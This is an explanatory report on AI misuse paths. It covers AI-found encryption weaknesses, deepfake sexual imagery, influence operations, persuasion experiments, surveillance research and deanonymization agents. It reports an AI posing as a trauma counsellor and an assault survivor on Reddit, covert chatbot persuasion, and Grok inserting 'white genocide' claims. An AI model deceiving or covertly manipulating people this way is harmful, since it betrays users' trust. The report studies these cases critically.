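Cryptographers trust that certain mathematical problems can't be solved quickly because many clever people have tried and failed, but nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026), Pimpale called these assumptions shaky and warned that AI might overturn them by doing new mathematics.

Governments were already preparing for another threat to the same systems. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates using the physics of very small particles, could break today's public-key encryption. The US standards agency NIST has approved replacements based on different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography. In June 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to switch to these replacements faster, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026)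 set out how to carry out the order.

### The December 2026 disclosures

VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the new findings were secret for months. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the Trump administration since the summer. They said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

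The public learned of this on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American secrets, issued a warning with two other US government bodies. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of classified and military systems to switch to post-quantum methods faster. Its guidance listed older methods to remove but did not say that anyone had broken them. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight technology companies backed the call for a faster switch the same day.

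Many people confused these discoveries with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Those papers concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum replacements, and described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. NIST (2026) assessed the research and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its new standards.

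On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about the unpublished findings. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

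The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The announcement was still an attention hazard, since adversaries learned from it that there was something to find, but the companies could hardly have persuaded anyone to hurry without it.

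Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the claims some outside support. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the NSA had briefed the centre, and Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat.

### Why the repair takes years

A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method affects every program that uses the method, even those written correctly, while a vulnerability in one browser is a problem for one company. Changing a few lines of code won't fix the weakness, because the code already does what its programmers intended.

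First, someone has to find a replacement that is not also weak, and the only real test is for many experts to attack it for a long time. NIST began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. This step, at least, was mostly complete by the time of the AI discoveries.

Organisations then have to find every place where they use the old method, which may include card readers, satellites, door locks and software from companies that no longer exist. Both ends of a connection must support the new method, so a bank can't drop the old one until its customers' devices support the new one too. Some devices have the old method built into their chips. The NSA warns that organisations that keep buying such equipment may later have to replace it, which would be expensive.

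| Who is switching | Planned completion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Most important US government systems, for encryption keys | 2030 |
| Most important US government systems, for digital signatures | 2031 |
| US federal agencies as a whole | 2035 |

Anthropic and OpenAI originally planned to take several years. They have plenty of money and engineers and understand the danger, yet they still expect to need until 2027. A hospital or town council will probably take much longer. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA suggests that operators who can't yet upgrade may be able to use larger versions of established methods as a stopgap.

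The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that a rushed upgrade would cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline. One lasting improvement would be to build systems that let engineers replace one cryptographic method with another without rebuilding everything. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this agility as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single method.

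Even a completed switch to new encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. A spy agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once it can break the old encryption, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting messages to decrypt later. Patching a software vulnerability at least prevents the next theft, but here the theft may have happened years before the harm. Stolen card numbers will have expired by then, but medical records and the names of informants may still be dangerous if exposed.

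### Should the research slow down?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should be careful about disclosure without slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, says that encryption earns trust by surviving determined attempts to break it. She accepts that researchers should report dangerous findings responsibly and allow time for repairs. But she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies, so a pause by honest researchers would not stop their adversaries. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

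The December findings support her on one point, since two companies found weaknesses separately and a third could presumably do the same. Without those discoveries, the US government would have had less reason to hurry anyone that month.

Her argument is weaker where repairs are slow. If a method takes five years to replace, finding a practical attack in the first year helps defenders little more than an early warning would, and it creates an attack that others could steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A mathematical idea may fit on a few pages, which makes it easier to steal than the weights of a large model. Researchers could in principle stop once they know that a weakness is real, but they may need to develop the practical attack to find out how urgent the repair is.

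The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. In a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google had also paused, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant findings. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

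One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had taken nearly two months at Anthropic, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead, provided that Chinese researchers were working on the same problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried to control strong encryption programs in the 1990s and ultimately failed, but those programs were already spreading. Few people have the new findings so far, so secrecy may last a little longer this time.

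### Knowledge in a few hands

Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected methods. Outside experts have guessed at them from the NSA's guidance and from remarks by people who may have been briefed, but nobody has confirmed the guesses. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Without more detail, a business can't easily tell which of its systems to replace first.

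Soghoian is more worried about who knows of the findings. As he understands it, the people who have seen them are sworn to secrecy, and academic cryptographers who speak out risk losing access to the most important event of their careers. The NSA has been the most useful public source of technical information, but many cryptographers distrust it because it also works to break codes. A rule giving the NSA the first look at new weaknesses would let it decide, at least for a time, whether to have them repaired or to use them. Reuters' sources also said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work if the government classified it.

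Outside cryptographers could read the lattice papers, work out how much computing an attack would need and conclude that systems in use were safe. They can't do that with the unpublished findings, so the public has to rely on assurances of safety from two companies and a few government agencies. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He also wants NIST to represent the government in public instead of the NSA. Each extra person briefed makes a leak more likely, but a small panel could confirm how serious the weaknesses are without publishing the method.

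## What paths run from synthetic media and persuasion research?

Synthetic media is images, video, sound and text made by AI. Besides voice-cloning fraud, it has led to two main kinds of misuse. Some people make sexual images of others without their consent, and some governments and political groups run influence operations, which are deceptive campaigns to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Making a fake sexual picture of a classmate now takes only a photograph and an app, unlike finding a weakness in encryption, which takes rare mathematical skill. The evidence of harm is much stronger for sexual images than for influence operations, although early warnings focused on politics.

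### Shared models

People faked sexual photographs before AI, but a convincing fake took skill with editing software. Open-weight image generators, which spread from 2022, could produce realistic people from a written description. Depicting a particular person usually required fine-tuning the generator on photographs of them, which was expensive and difficult. Researchers then found a way to train a small add-on file instead of changing the whole model. These files have many legitimate uses, such as teaching a generator an artist's own style. People can train them on home computers and share them easily, so only one person has to do the training.

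In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how common this had become. On one popular model-sharing site, they found 34,439 models that their makers had labelled as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded these 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 models of real people from two sites and found that 96 per cent depicted women. Not all the "celebrities" were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

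Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 models, which were downloaded more than 5,000 times per uploader on average. Concordia AI and Z.AI warned about this pattern, in which a few skilled people supply many who lack the skill. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips on the site totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model.

These figures count files and downloads, so they don't measure how many images people made or how many were sexual. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run the models. Only 14.5 per cent carried the tag "sexy", but makers had a reason to avoid it, because the site banned suggestive pictures of real people. The ban applied to pictures on the site, not to what a downloaded model could produce on someone's own computer.

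The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when a developer released a better open image generator. By December, 44 per cent of the new add-ons for it in the study's sample depicted real people. The generator was a general-purpose tool, so a review of only what it could do on release day would have missed most of this.

### Ready-made applications

Using a shared add-on still requires running an image generator, but applications have removed that step too. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds images of child sexual abuse online and gets them removed. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), production of such images has shifted from technical specialists to ordinary users, and a single application can now do what used to take several tools. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, this is a shift from a data hazard to a product hazard.

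In 2025 the IWF confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14 per cent more than in the previous year, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so if the two totals are comparable, still images must have fallen by about a third. Images then rose again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 against 4,512 in the whole of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These swings suggest that the count depends partly on where analysts look.

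AI material is still a small part of the problem. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports in total, so the AI share was below 0.2 per cent. The true share is probably higher, since one report can cover many images and analysts can't always tell that an image is synthetic. Often they can tell only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened.

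Synthetic abuse imagery harms real children. Offenders train models on photographs of children who have already suffered abuse, and blackmailers threaten children with fakes. Of the AI videos found in 2025, 65 per cent fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other videos. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the illegal AI images.

Children are also reporting more fakes themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes a British service that lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. The service received 420 reports of pictures that children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

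Fake nudes have a short path to harm because nobody has to be deceived. One can humiliate a girl even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, and the audience may be just one school class. A voice-cloning scam, by contrast, fails if the target hangs up, and the bank may still freeze the money if the target pays. Once a fake nude exists, very little can stop the harm, so most opportunities to prevent it come earlier, with the people who build, host and sell the tools.

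Hosting sites can block some of these models. The site that Hawkins and colleagues studied reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse imagery, and the researchers found no models there for realistic pictures of minors. But skilled offenders have moved to places without such restrictions. On one hidden forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models, some trained to depict identified victims. In February 2025 the British government announced a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such image generators. It is also giving bodies like the IWF the power to test whether AI models can produce this imagery, which is legally awkward because a successful test creates a criminal image.

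### How persuasive is AI?

An influence operation takes more steps to cause harm. Somebody has to produce the content, get it in front of real people and change what they think or do. AI has made the content very cheap to produce. Large experiments since 2024 have mostly tested the last step, by paying people to talk to a chatbot that tries to persuade them.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinion 9.4 points more than no persuasion did. Talking was 41 to 52 per cent more effective than reading a short AI-written message. In a follow-up a month later, around 40 per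 cent of the effect remained.

Using personal information to tailor arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than half a point. Persuasion depended much more on how many factual claims the model made. About 30 per cent of these claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16 per cent on average. However, telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

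Extra training for persuasion made a small open model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. Keeping the best models closed would therefore do little to stop a propagandist with a modest budget from using persuasive AI.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experts included world debating champions, who chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes.

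| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. This helps explain the result, but a real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did in the same kind of text conversation.

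*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising. A chatbot conversation raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Some of the difference may come from the extra time and attention, since the video lasted a minute at most and the typical chat involved about 600 words of argument.

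A persuasion test that measures only attitudes could miss a model that is good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

### Reaching an audience

In all these experiments, researchers recruited the audience. In another set of experiments, on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A propagandist has to find people willing to argue about politics with a stranger for nine minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) called a critical bottleneck.

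Companies' reports on real campaigns are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website listed eminent experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. Most of the posts got few views, although the group's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It placed a China-linked campaign in Category One, meaning it stayed on one platform and reached no wider audience. The Decoder reports that none of the campaigns in an earlier batch of cases rose above Category Two.

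The Russian group didn't need AI for much of its content. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. AI helped with a task that was already easy, and the operators still lacked readers.

Some operators now use AI for distribution as well. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked for code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms. Such code saves labour but doesn't ensure that anyone reads the posts. States can also hire people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports on an individual linked to Chinese law enforcement whose requests suggested a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort against dissent.

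Like Anthropic's reports on hacking, these cover only the users a company caught, and a very successful operation might be the hardest to find. View counts also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Still, public evidence suggests that most influence operations are limited by how much attention they get, rather than by how much they can produce or how persuasive it is.

### When the chatbot already has an audience

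Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so whoever controls a popular one already has a large audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether such a person could use it to change users' views. The researchers built a chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 regular users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

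Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The smaller shift is compatible with no effect.

The main problem was getting basic income to come up. After five weeks, only a third of users in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40 per cent of the hidden-persuasion group still never saw a mention. Low exposure explains only part of the gap between hidden persuasion and open conversation, because a passing remark also seems to be much weaker than a real argument. If the hidden arguments affected only the people who saw them, the effect on those people was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the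 open conversation's effect.

The comparison favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect straight away. Even if that effect faded to 40 per cent of its initial size within a month, as in the 2025 experiments, it would still be about four times as large as the effect of the hidden persuasion.

A shift of one point could matter in a close election if a chatbot reached most voters, so the result isn't entirely reassuring. It does suggest that a company wanting a large effect would have to be obvious about it. An obvious case occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

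### The Zurich experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion there without telling the users or the moderators. They posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder.

According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent. A team member checked each comment for harmful content before posting it, so the invented identities evidently passed.

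In a draft of the results, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. They also wrote that users never said they suspected AI was involved. The persuasion figure should be treated with caution because the team excluded posts that their authors later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061 posts it had answered.

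Critics objected to the experiment itself as well as to what others might do with the findings. People had come for honest discussion, sometimes of painful topics, and had unknowingly become research subjects. Live Science reports that Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university at first stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but 404 Media reports that the advice was not binding.

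The moderators opposed publication because they feared it would encourage similar experiments. The researchers replied that the findings would help people understand and resist AI manipulation, and that platforms needed to build safeguards. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

Withholding the paper did little to keep the idea from propagandists, since the draft and the news coverage had already spread it. It may discourage imitators, because it denied the team the usual reward for research. But it also meant that the figure of "three to six times" spread without the review that might have corrected it.

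Hackenburg and colleagues later showed, without secretly experimenting on a forum, that AI can out-persuade experts. But a study of paid volunteers can't show whether ordinary forum users would notice an AI, so the Zurich data had some value of their own. The Zurich researchers could have confidentially reported to Reddit whatever would help detect similar accounts, without gaining the prestige of a publication.

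### What the early forecasts missed

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues warned of realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. Two years later Tim Hwang wrote *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment* for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hwang was more cautious, arguing that propagandists are practical and will not pay for a deepfake (an AI-made fake of a real person) when a crudely edited or mislabelled clip would do. He expected that, over time, the greatest threat would come from deepfakes that technically sophisticated groups made for a particular purpose.

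The point about cheap substitutes has held up well. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to imitate without AI. The Russian group with its copied articles fits this pattern. The prediction about sophisticated groups has less public support so far, though a fake that fooled everyone would not be on record as a fake.

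Hwang's assessment was about disinformation, so it barely covered private abuse, although evidence of that abuse was already available. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted about 14,700 deepfake videos online and found that 96 per cent were pornography made without consent. Anyone who started in 2020 from existing misuse, rather than from what a hostile state might do to elections, would have found men making sexual videos of women and had reason to ask what would happen when doing so no longer took any skill.

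## What paths run from computer vision and personal-data inference to surveillance?

Surveillance divides opinion more than making fake nudes of classmates does, because companies, police forces and governments often carry it out legally. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, helps cars brake for pedestrians but can also help a network of cameras follow someone across a city. Other research infers private facts about people, such as their sexual orientation or real name, from what they post online.

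Institutions also have fewer steps to complete than fraudsters do. A police force already has cameras, databases and the power to arrest people, and often it mainly lacks the staff to watch the footage. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that most commercial surveillance cameras now come with software that analyses the picture. Developers had to train older versions laboriously on a narrow set of objects, often with poor results. Newer models handle ordinary language as well as images, so an operator could type a description of what to look for.

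### Whose use counts as misuse?

Much harmful surveillance isn't misuse if misuse means hurting someone on purpose. Officers who search for a suspect with facial recognition usually think they are protecting the public, and when the software matches the wrong person, the arrest is a mistake. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew et al., 2023) mentions at least four wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, all of Black men.

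Researchers also disagree about what surveillance is. Kalluri and colleagues define it broadly to cover anyone who gathers or attends to data that can be connected to other people. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, prefer a narrower definition that requires potential or actual harm, coercion or control. A car that detects pedestrians might count only under the broad definition. The narrow definition is closer to what worries people, but applying it requires knowing who will use a result and why, which is rarely clear from a research paper.

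A legal use can still be harmful. Garcia and Katirai point out that the European Union's AI Act exempts military applications, so an army may use kinds of emotion recognition that the act bans for civilians. In some countries gay sex is punishable by death, and police there who used AI to find gay men would be enforcing the law. An assessor will usually learn more by asking who would watch whom, and what could then happen to the people watched, than by asking whether the use is legal.

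### Tracing papers to patents

Most work on paths to harm tries to predict what will follow a release. Kalluri and colleagues instead examined what had already followed, using patents that cite research papers. A patent publicly describes an invention in the applicant's own words, so the citation links the research to an intended use. A version of their study appeared in Nature in 2025.

The researchers took papers from three decades of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the most influential in the field, and linked more than 19,000 of them to more than 23,000 patents. They then closely read 100 of the papers and 100 patents that cite them, and recorded the most specific kind of human data each dealt with.

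| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the human body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people | 1% | 5% |
| **All human data** | **90%** | **86%** |
| Not specified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

The 90 and 86 per cent figures include software that analyses a picture of an office with nobody in it. It is harder to dismiss the finding that 71 per cent of the papers and 65 per cent of the patents dealt with human bodies or body parts.

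For the full collection, Kalluri and colleagues searched the patents for words that suggest surveillance. Among papers cited by at least one patent, half of those from the 1990s had a link to a surveillance patent, compared with 79 per cent of those from the 2010s. The number of papers with such a link rose more than fivefold, mostly because the number of papers cited by patents grew 3.5-fold. The share linked to surveillance grew only about 1.6-fold.

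The word list is the weakest part of the method. It contains "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "pedestrian" and "purchase". The researchers checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often refers to computer memory, but a search for "hand" would presumably still catch "on the other hand". A paper is linked to surveillance if just one patent that cites it contains just one of the listed words. Nearly half of the patents contained a listed word, so even if those patents were scattered at random, a paper cited by three patents would have about an 86 per cent chance of being linked to surveillance.

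Researchers at CSET got a very different figure by looking at what papers were about. They estimated that less than 10 per cent of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 dealt with tasks, such as facial recognition, that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. The two findings are compatible because the most common tasks in the field were general-purpose ones, which makes a paper's topic a poor guide to its eventual uses. For example, a surveillance company can use a better way of finding the edges of shapes in a picture, even if the research had nothing to do with surveillance.

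A paper's wording can also obscure that its method applies to people. Computer vision researchers often use "object" for anything that software can detect, including people. Kalluri and colleagues found a paper on classifying objects whose text never mentioned humans, although tiny labels in its first figure included "person sitting". Myra Cheng, one of those colleagues, argues in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this habit makes it easier to ignore what a method might do to people. The team gives examples but doesn't measure how common the habit is, and "object" is a natural word for software that finds chairs as well as people. Still, a reviewer who searched only for mentions of people would miss some relevant papers.

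### What a patent citation can prove

Many patents never become products, and companies also take out patents to block rivals or attract investors. Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016), in *Win, lose or draw?*, surveyed American inventors and found that 55 per cent of inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan had reached the market. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) cites a figure of 21.5 per cent, from an analysis of a US small-business research programme and the Department of Defense. Neither figure is specific to surveillance, but they suggest that many of the roughly 11,000 surveillance patents never led to a working system.

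Patents also omit some existing systems. American companies rate trade secrets above patents for protecting their inventions, and about 6,500 US patents were under secrecy orders in 2024, for reasons that include national security. The count may therefore be too low for the most sensitive uses even if it is too high overall.

A citation is also weak evidence that the inventor needed the paper. Applicants cite earlier work to show what is new about their invention, and patent examiners add more citations later. Callaert, Pellens and van Looy (2013), in *Sources of inspiration?*, interviewed 33 inventors in Belgium, who rated half of the scientific references in their patents as unimportant or as background. Patents also often omit research that the invention did depend on. Nagaoka and Yamauchi (2015), in *The Use of Science for Inventions and its Identification*, surveyed inventors who had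 applied for patents in Japan. Of the inventions that depended on important scientific sources, only 17 per cent clearly cited those sources in the patent.

Patent tracing can't show whether withholding one paper would have prevented anything, because even if an inventor relied on that paper, somebody else might have published the same idea a few months later. It is better at showing the overall direction of a field. At 74 per cent of the institutions that Kalluri and colleagues could assess, most of the papers cited in patents were linked to surveillance patents. Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, told Trinity College Dublin that this contradicts the usual view that only a small part of computer vision research is harmful. Her conclusion depends on accepting the word list, which doesn't separate harmful uses from harmless ones.

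Garcia and Katirai followed companies instead of citations. They listed 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, then searched company websites, the wider web and public databases for military or surveillance work. They found such work for 44 per cent of the sponsors, and about 30 per cent of those did not disclose it publicly. This evidence is closer to what companies sell, but it doesn't connect specific papers to specific products. In the 44 per cent figure, a conglomerate with one military division also counts the same as a firm that makes only surveillance equipment.

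### Sexual orientation from photographs

Researchers who infer private facts about individuals have had to decide whether to publish, and the best-known dispute began in 2017. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University had applied facial recognition software to more than 35,000 photographs from an American dating site. Given one gay man and one straight man, the computer told them apart 81 per cent of the time from a single photograph of each, and 91 per cent from five. The figures for women were 71 and 83 per cent.

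A government that punishes homosexuality would have an obvious use for software that infers sexual orientation from photographs, and so might a blackmailer or a hostile family. Wang and Kosinski nevertheless held back little. They put data and analysis code online, after anonymising the data to protect the people in the photographs. In *Author Note*, a defence last updated in 2022, they say that they built no new tool and used only standard methods and public data. They believed that companies and governments already knew what such software could do, and wanted gay people and lawmakers to know as well.

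Kosinski had seen a warning work before. In 2013 he published a paper on what people's Facebook "likes" reveal about them, and within weeks Facebook stopped making likes public by default. But people can't make their faces private in the same way. Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy laws can protect everyone, and conclude that gay people's safety depends on how tolerant their society is. If they are right, their warning about faces was least useful to gay people in the least tolerant societies, who are in the most danger.

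Two large American LGBTQ organisations called the study "junk science". Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell criticised it in more detail in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* Kosinski and Wang had linked their results to face shape and prenatal hormones. The critics surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that the answer to one question about eyeshadow was enough to pick out the lesbian in a pair of women 63 per cent of the time. Seven questions about things like makeup, hair and glasses raised this to 70 per cent, about as good as the software with one photograph. The critics concluded that the software was mostly detecting grooming, style and camera angle. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, also found that software could make these predictions on new data, but agreed that camera angle might partly explain them.

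The cause affects which pictures can be misused. If the software relies on style and pose, it should do worse on passport photographs than on pictures people choose for themselves. It could still work on social media profiles, which are easy to collect.

Success with pairs also makes the software sound more useful to an adversary than it is. Kosinski and Wang describe a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the software ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 would be gay and 53 straight. The tool could do harm even if the science is poor, because a police force that didn't care about mistakes could still act on that list, which would put the 53 straight men in danger too.

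### Where a photograph was taken

In 2023, graduate students at Stanford built PIGEON, a model that estimates where a photograph was taken. Such a model can help a journalist check a video from a war, but it can also help a stalker find someone who has moved away. The students published a paper on their method but kept the trained model private because of this risk. That mainly hindered people who couldn't rebuild the model from the paper, and only for a while. By the spring of 2025, ordinary users had discovered that ChatGPT could often work out where a photograph was taken.

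### Naming anonymous writers

People who write under a pseudonym often give away enough to identify them, such as their job, their city and where they studied. Most have been protected by the hours it takes an investigator to piece these details together. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents remove that protection. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed anything that named them directly, and asked an agent to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly (67 per cent), got 25 wrong, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

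People who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying hard to stay anonymous, so the agent would probably identify fewer people who write more carefully. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had released after removing some identifying details. It seemed to identify nine of 33 scientists, although the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

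Governments could use such an agent to find dissidents, companies to link forum posts to customers, and scammers to research their targets. Most of them could already pay someone to unmask one important person, so the main change is how many people they can afford to pursue. At $4 each, checking 10,000 accounts would cost $40,000. If those accounts were as easy to identify as the ones in the test, the agent would name the right person for about 6,700 of them and the wrong person for about 740.

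ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues, who published their results but not the agent, its exact instructions, their matching code or the processed data. They argued that any moderately skilled group could already do the same with public tools, that almost anyone will be able to with future models, and that people needed a warning while it still took some effort. This argument is more convincing for a security service than for a jealous former partner, who might not manage the same thing without finished code, so withholding the code probably did some good.

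The warning is most useful to websites, which can limit how quickly anyone downloads their users' posts. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this kind of misuse, because each request looks like ordinary work. Users can reveal less in future posts, but that won't protect them from anyone who has already copied their old ones.

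## Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

Lermen and colleagues published their work on unmasking anonymous writers as a warning, but a stalker could also use it. In their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe set out a way to weigh these two effects. They borrowed the idea of the offence-defence balance from international relations, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Scholars had applied the idea to weapons such as the machine gun, and Shevlane and Dafoe used it to ask whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers or defenders more.

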